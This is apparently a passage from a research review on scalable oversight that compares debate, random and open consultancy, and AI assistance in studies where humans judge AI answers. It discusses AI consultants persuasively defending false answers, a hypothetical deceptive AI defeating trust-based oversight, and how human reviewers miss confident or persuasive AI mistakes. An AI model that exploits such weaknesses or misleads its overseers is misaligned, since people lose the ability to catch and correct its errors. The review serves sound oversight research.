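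### Balancing what judges believe

The judges in the story experiments had little reason to favour either answer at the start, but judges of questions about the real world may already hold a mistaken view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* around such views. They wrote true and false claims about each of ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for instance, will probably get a question about US policy towards them wrong.

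The researchers had about half of the judges start with the correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, so judges could either improve or get worse. Without this balance, a method could look good only because most of its judges already knew the answer.

Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single question. They chose between two claims, read a debate or a consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, in which the researchers assigned the consultant each claim in turn, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

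These results support debate over consultancy less strongly than they first appear to. The percentages suggest only about 90 people read a debate and 80 a consultancy, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, despite the balancing. A consultancy score near 50% means people accepted false claims about as often as true ones. If they accepted 80% of both, they would score 74% with a consultant that was wrong 10% of the time.

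The mix of judges' beliefs can change a comparison just as the mix of errors can. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a judge with a correct or a false general belief. After debates, judges with correct beliefs were right 93% of the time and those with false beliefs 8%. After consultancies, the figures were 75% and 21%.

| Judges who start with the correct belief | After debate | After consultancy |
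|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 50% | 51% | 48% |
| 10% | 17% | 26% |

Debate does better when more than about 41% of the judges start with the correct belief. For this model, debate mainly reinforced the judge's initial belief, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to correct mistaken supervisors. Other models behaved differently, and some improved whether they started with the correct belief or the wrong one.

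The two mixes also interact. A consultant that is wrong half the time will often argue a well-informed judge out of a right answer, while one that is usually right would do this less often and would more often correct a mistaken judge. Debate experiments that balance both mixes therefore give consultancy few chances to help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which had people judge claims about COVID-19, also made its consultant right half the time, to make what it calls a fair comparison with debate. When the consultant agreed with the judge's starting belief, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%.

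### The dispute over the right baseline

Even researchers who favour debate accept that random consultancy is easy to beat, and Kenton and colleagues say this about their own results. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare the finding that debate beats random consultancy to finding that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

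The researcher who proposed open consultancy in 2024 argued that it is usually a better method than random consultancy, and therefore a more demanding test for debate. In the original proposal, developers would train the AI to choose the answer it could defend most convincingly, then use the trained AI's choice as the final answer.

Letting the AI choose which answer to argue for could work even if the AI is inclined to mislead people. Suppose the best argument for the true answer to a question would convince the judge 70% of the time, and the best argument for the false answer 60% of the time. In random consultancy, the judge would be correct 70% of the time when the consultant argues for the true answer and 40% of the time when it argues for the false one, for an average of 55%. An AI trained to be as convincing as possible would always argue for the true answer, because that argument succeeds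 more often. Its choice would therefore reveal the correct answer every time, even though the judge can barely tell the two arguments apart, and random assignment discards that information.

The argument fails when the false answer is easier to defend. If the two figures were reversed, random consultancy would be correct 45% of the time and open consultancy would never be correct. A debate researcher objected that there is no general reason to expect the truth to be more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side. A skilled AI could write a plausible proof that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two, and each side can point out errors in the other's proof. An argument's persuasiveness therefore depends on the method, so the 70% and 60% from consultancy can't be assumed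 to hold in debate.

The objection matters most when the AI knows much more than its judge, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to handle. Open consultancy is more likely to work where judges make random errors but aren't systematically fooled. Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't decide between these views, because their consultant argued for the answer the model believed, without having learned which answers were easiest to defend. They also scored the judge's verdict instead of the AI's choice.

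Open consultancy lets the AI's knowledge influence which answer the judge hears, so it should be compared with open debate, where one debater can also choose its answer. Comparing it with a debate between assigned answers would make it hard to separate the benefit of the AI's knowledge from the benefit of the method. Some later experiments, such as *Confirmation bias* (2025), have used open consultancy as a baseline and tested additions to it.

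### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think open consultancy has the opposite problem from random consultancy, because an honest AI makes the oversight method look good. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In their tests on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90%, although it involves no oversight. A future AI with a reason to deceive could reduce that score to zero.

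They propose to measure how much better the AI does by telling the truth. Their *agent score difference* compares two sessions on the same question, one in which the AI argues for the right answer and one in which it argues for the wrong one:

agent score difference = ln(judge's probability for the right answer when the AI argues for it) − ln(judge's probability for the wrong answer when the AI argues for that)

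If the judge assigns a probability of 80% to an honest AI's answer and 60% to a lying AI's answer, the difference in log probability is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that the AI is more persuasive when it is honest. The researchers can calculate this difference without assuming how often the AI would lie.

They tried this on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a related scoring formula that avoids infinite values. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and a judge working alone scored 1.24. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 1.23 for a judge who read a single argument and asked no questions. The conversation seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. It was a small demonstration with one rather weak judge.

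The new measure is closer to the old one than the criticism suggests. If judges only accept or reject an answer, and the AI scores a point each time it wins, then the reward for honesty is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For consultancy, this difference is the gap in the formula near the start, so it ranks methods in the same order as accuracy with random assignment. Michael and colleagues' human consultants won about 88% of the time when they were right and 40% when they were wrong, a difference of 48 points. For debaters, the figures were 84% and 16%, a difference of 68 points. The new measure adds information mainly by using the judge's confidence.

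Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also estimate how often an AI would choose to tell the truth if it responded to these rewards. With their default setting and the average scores, their formula implies that the AI would argue for the wrong answer about 20% of the time under debate and 42% under consultancy. These figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how strongly the AI responds to the rewards, but they illustrate a limitation of every experiment that gives two oversight methods the same error rate. A method that works for training AI should make wrong answers rarer, and these experiments don't measure that benefit.

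### What random assignment is good for

Random assignment gives researchers about as many sessions with wrong answers as with right ones, so they can measure a judge's performance on both about equally well. If Michael and colleagues had let human consultants who could read the whole story choose which answer to argue for, only a handful of their 96 consultancies might have involved wrong answers.

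Assigning the wrong answer half the time also prevents the judge from using the consultant's choice as a clue. The choice would be strong evidence for an answer if the error rate were 10%, but at 50% it is no evidence, and the judge has to rely on what the consultant says. A judge who knew the error rate was 100% would have an easier task, since they could pick the other answer.

Michael and colleagues chose the design to represent a bad outcome of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give convincing answers instead of true ones. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time, so the 50% rate is a stress test and not a forecast.

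A realistic error rate might be close to 50% for the cases that people review. When an AI is usually right, judges may stop paying attention, much as screeners do when targets are rare. A developer could respond by sending people mainly the answers that other checks had marked as suspicious, which would be wrong much more often.

The harder problem is that assigned wrong answers may not resemble the ones an AI would choose. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a false answer often conceded, even when told not to, which makes the judge's job too easy. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the model argued for a wrong answer it would have given itself than when it argued for an assigned one. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, while random assignment spreads wrong answers over easy and hard questions alike. If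 so, reweighting the results of a random consultancy to the model's true error rate will still overestimate how many of its mistakes the judge would catch.

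## Oversight experiments that use the model's own errors

When an AI chooses its own answers, researchers don't have to wonder whether it defended a wrong answer less convincingly than it could have. But they still choose the questions, usually hard ones, because an AI that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. In four recent studies, the AI was wrong on 25% to 62% of the items that people judged with its help.

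### Conversations with an AI that is usually right

For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two experiments based on open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The AI was right on exactly 75% of the questions. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

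In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, one of which the AI got wrong. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but would have scored 75% by accepting everything the AI told them. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar advantage for open debate when their AI was wrong.

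Recchia and colleagues found no sign that the arguments lowered accuracy when the AI was right. If the arguments had no effect in those cases, the four-point gap in overall accuracy implies a gain of about 16 points when the AI was wrong. The same gain would add 8 points to overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong half the time, and less than one point with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time. The 16-point estimate is rough because each person saw only one AI error, so each group made only about 96 decisions on errors.

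People who had not read the arguments gave more accurate probabilities overall. They trusted the AI more, and it was right three times out of four. The same trust would have hurt their accuracy if the AI had been wrong half the time.

The experiment also illustrates a difficulty with natural errors, because the AI did not always repeat them to participants. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, or 38%. When the researchers read those 72 conversations, they found 20 in which GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when they asked it beforehand. In another 12, the participant had made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, or had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people drew contradictions out of the AI or pieced the answer together from what it told them, so the share of errors they caught by questioning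 it was closer to 21% than 38%.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. The list also did not help on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Each participant saw 12 wrong answers, so this second result is based on about 1,270 decisions and is much stronger evidence about AI errors than the first experiment could provide. The list made people slower to accept GPT-4's answer when that answer was right and made no difference when it was wrong, so the list probably would not have helped at any other error rate. The list itself may have been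 poor, since experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer as they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who finds one of the AI's claims to be true may take this as evidence for its conclusion.

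Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. The AI's error rate could not affect their score, but people who saw its answers would probably have scored lower if it had been wrong more often. At an error rate of 25%, seeing the AI's answer made no visible difference, although a group of ten gives only a rough comparison.

### Knowing when to defer

Recchia and colleagues wanted to understand a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought this was partly because of how people questioned the model.

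In the reanalysis, people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly after a longer conversation. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, compared with 3.6 and 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment. On reading-comprehension questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The transcripts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because people who question the model carefully would also ask more about questions they find difficult.

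If the suggestion is right, the result depended on which questions the model got wrong. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, and the AI is right on 60 of the 100. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly, it is right on 36 of the questions the person doesn't know, and the team scores 76%. If all its mistakes are on questions the person doesn't know, it is right on only 20 of them, and the team scores 60%, the same as the AI alone. In both cases, the AI's error rate is 40% and the person never evaluates its answers. As models learn the facts that ordinary people know, their remaining mistakes should look more like the second case.

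### Giving people the answers the AI is least sure of

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who check whether a chatbot's statements are true. They took 1,918 sentences from the replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and had specially trained raters establish which were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters working without the fact-checker were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

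The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They kept its verdict when more than 62% of the runs agreed and used people's judgments for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Combining the two in this way gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.)

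This selection raised the AI's error rate from about 12% to 40% without anyone planting or assigning an error. It also left the AI less accurate than people, which is when Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams do best. A company could use the same rule to decide which sentences to send to people, so they might have to review sentences like these in practice, unlike an artificial set with many errors.

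But the rule selects only errors the fact-checker made with lower confidence. The fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences. It made the other 125 or so with high confidence, and nobody would review them under this arrangement. An experiment on the 280 sentences therefore can't show how well people catch confident mistakes, which may come with more persuasive evidence and reasoning.

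Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output people should see. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each saw different parts of the output or none of it. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
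| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives the unassisted average as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.)

Showing raters only search results and quotations, which the researchers call evidence, helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. These raters did no worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right, and their average accuracy was 64.9%. This was a weak test of debate, because they had twice as much to read as any other group and the AI had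 not been trained to argue for both sides.

Evidence alone worked best on these 280 sentences because the AI was wrong so often. Compared with the full output, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 19 when the AI was wrong, so the two would give equal accuracy at an error rate of about 26%. If people had behaved the same way at the AI's usual error rate of 12%, the full output would have given higher average accuracy, by about 3.5 points. Jain and colleagues also report that some of the fuller forms of assistance did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

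When the researchers collected more judgments from people with evidence, the accuracy of the majority vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. But these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the final round, unassisted raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the same sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the full output with a confidence figure now lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

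Every round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so the error mix did not change. Reweighting the earlier results to another error rate would still have given misleading predictions for experienced raters, because q1 and q0 also depend on the raters' skill.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and signs of deception by an AI. GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 50%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The best rule the researchers tried added 0.4 points.

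The researchers tested assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident, taking the lowest tenth from most of the collections. The AI got 62% of these questions wrong. In one form of assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

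Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, because the help was concentrated where the AI was right. But people who saw the AI's suggestions did at least as well on its mistakes as people who didn't, so by this comparison there was no overreliance. The test set contained only about 76 of these mistakes, too few to reliably detect a real gain of five points. The comparison is also imperfect because the instructions let participants use the internet and other AI tools even when the experiment gave them no assistance.

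Because the assistance helped on both kinds of question, it should help at any error rate. If the results were reweighted to the AI's overall error rate of 31%, the gain would be almost 14 points instead of 10. That estimate is probably too high, because people without assistance were right on only 28% of the low-confidence questions but 44% of the full set, so they would have less room to improve on ordinary questions.

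The deception questions asked people to read an AI's conversations or actions and decide whether it was behaving suspiciously. On these questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was about the same whether its verdict was right or wrong. It was right on 14 of the 17 deception questions (82%) in the low-confidence test set, compared with 73% of the deception questions overall. A company that used confidence to decide which of these cases people should review would therefore do little better than choosing at random, and most of the model's mistakes would go unreviewed.

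### Choosing tasks that the AI finds hard

Shi and colleagues selected whole collections of questions instead of individual questions. They considered more than forty and kept only those with reliable answers and an AI accuracy below 70% in a trial run. They rejected collections mainly because the AI did too well on them. For example, it was right 95.8% of the time on one that tested whether it could spot hidden backdoors in code. The final set has 3,957 items from eight collections, which cover tasks such as detecting lies, judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe, and checking facts.

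This rule keeps the error rate high. Of the two main models, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and Gemini on about 37%.

The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people as the panel's answer. Some people worked alone. Others had *Top-N assistance*, which showed them up to three likely answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence, so that people would not simply pick the one it rated most likely.

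People often picked Sonnet's top-ranked answer even when it was wrong. On the lie-detection items where that answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On a collection of questions about emotional intelligence, they did so 16% of the time. Both rates are worse than chance. Since people couldn't see the ranking, the rationale for the wrong answer was presumably more convincing than the rationale for the right one.

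With Top-N assistance, panels were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for panels without assistance. Where Sonnet was right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from about 76% to 84%. The effect on overall accuracy at Sonnet's error rate was therefore:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

The break-even error rate is 7.3/(7.3 + 16.1), or about 31%. This is almost exactly the lowest error rate that the rule for choosing collections allowed, which helps explain why assistance seemed to make hardly any difference. The table shows the results reweighted to other error rates.

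| Error rate | AI alone | Panel without assistance | Panel with Top-N | Effect (points) | AI errors corrected per 1,000 items, without and with Top-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 56.5% | 52.1% | −4.4 | 184 and 103 |
| 34.7% (as tested) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 | 127 and 71 |
| 20% | 80% | 68.4% | 71.0% | +2.6 | 73 and 41 |
| 10% | 90% | 72.3% | 77.3% | +5.0 | 37 and 21 |
| 5% | 95% | 74.3% | 80.4% | +6.1 | 18 and 10 |

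At every error rate, people with assistance would correct 44% fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The other form of assistance divided each task into smaller parts. Gemini answered the parts it was confident about, and people were supposed to answer the rest, but they mostly reviewed Gemini's answers. On a collection about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the parts. This assistance raised accuracy by 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lowered it by 14.4 points where Gemini was wrong, so it would have no net effect at an error rate of about 44%. It improved overall accuracy by 2 points at Gemini's own error rate and would improve it by almost 9 points at an error rate of 10%. The two forms of assistance used different models, so we can't tell from the results which form is better.

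### How far to trust the reweighted figures

These figures come from comparing groups that may have differed from the start. Shi and colleagues ran each form of assistance as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so they describe the comparisons as observational. Some groups were also very small. For instance, only 11 people judged the safety of agents' plans without assistance.

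How the researchers handled the data also affected the results. For one collection, they initially compared unassisted panels with about seven answers per question to assisted panels with about three. Larger panels are more accurate, so this difference alone made assistance look harmful when it was helpful. The researchers corrected the problem, but it is a reason to be cautious about an overall difference of less than one point.

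"AI wrong" also means something slightly different here than in most of the earlier experiments. It refers to the answer Sonnet gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice that people saw. On two collections, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted people. On one of them, a set of 300 factual questions, Top-N assistance lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of the apparent harm may have come from Sonnet giving worse advice without web search.

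Without that one collection, Top-N assistance would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8. On another collection, about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently, assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The average effect depends on the mix of tasks as well as the error rate.

Reweighting also makes the usual assumption that people's behaviour stays constant. The 5% row in the table describes the same kinds of task with fewer AI errors. It doesn't predict results on the backdoor-detection task that the researchers left out, where the AI's few errors may be quite unlike the ones people saw.

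### Why a higher average can mean worse oversight

At an error rate of 10%, the reweighted results favour Top-N assistance by 5 points. But the panel would still score only 77%, compared with the AI's 90%, so replacing the AI's answers with the panel's would lower average accuracy. People are worth asking because they might notice some of the AI's mistakes, but assistance makes them worse at that.

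Suppose a company checks an answer whenever the panel and the AI disagree, and each question has two possible answers. In 1,000 items, assistance would prevent about 66 unnecessary checks, because people would object to fewer right answers. It would also let through about 16 more wrong answers (79 instead of 63). If letting a wrong answer through is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary check, the company is better off without the assistance. At an error rate of 5%, it would have to be almost nine times as bad, because there are fewer errors to miss.

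On detailed plans that were unsafe, panels without assistance were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for panels with Top-N assistance, so assistance almost doubled the error rate. But assisted panels did better on safe plans. Rejecting a safe plan usually causes a delay, while approving an unsafe one could cause an accident. Judgments that repeat the AI's mistakes would also be a poor training signal.

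Assistance also lowers the highest accuracy that any method of combining people and the AI could reach. At an error rate of 10%, someone who always knew whether to believe the unassisted panel or the AI would be right 93.7% of the time. With Top-N assistance, this limit falls to 92.1%, even though the panel is more accurate than it is without assistance. No method comes close to the limit yet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of collections, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the panel or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

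Assistance avoids this conflict if it helps people both when the model is right and when it is wrong. The evidence that Jain and colleagues gave their less experienced raters came closest to doing this. At their fact-checker's usual error rate of 12%, also showing its reasoning and verdicts would have raised average accuracy by another 3.5 points, but raters would have been right on only 45% of its mistakes instead of 64%. Evidence alone would therefore still be the better choice if repeating one of the fact-checker's mistakes did more than about two and a half times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a correct verdict.
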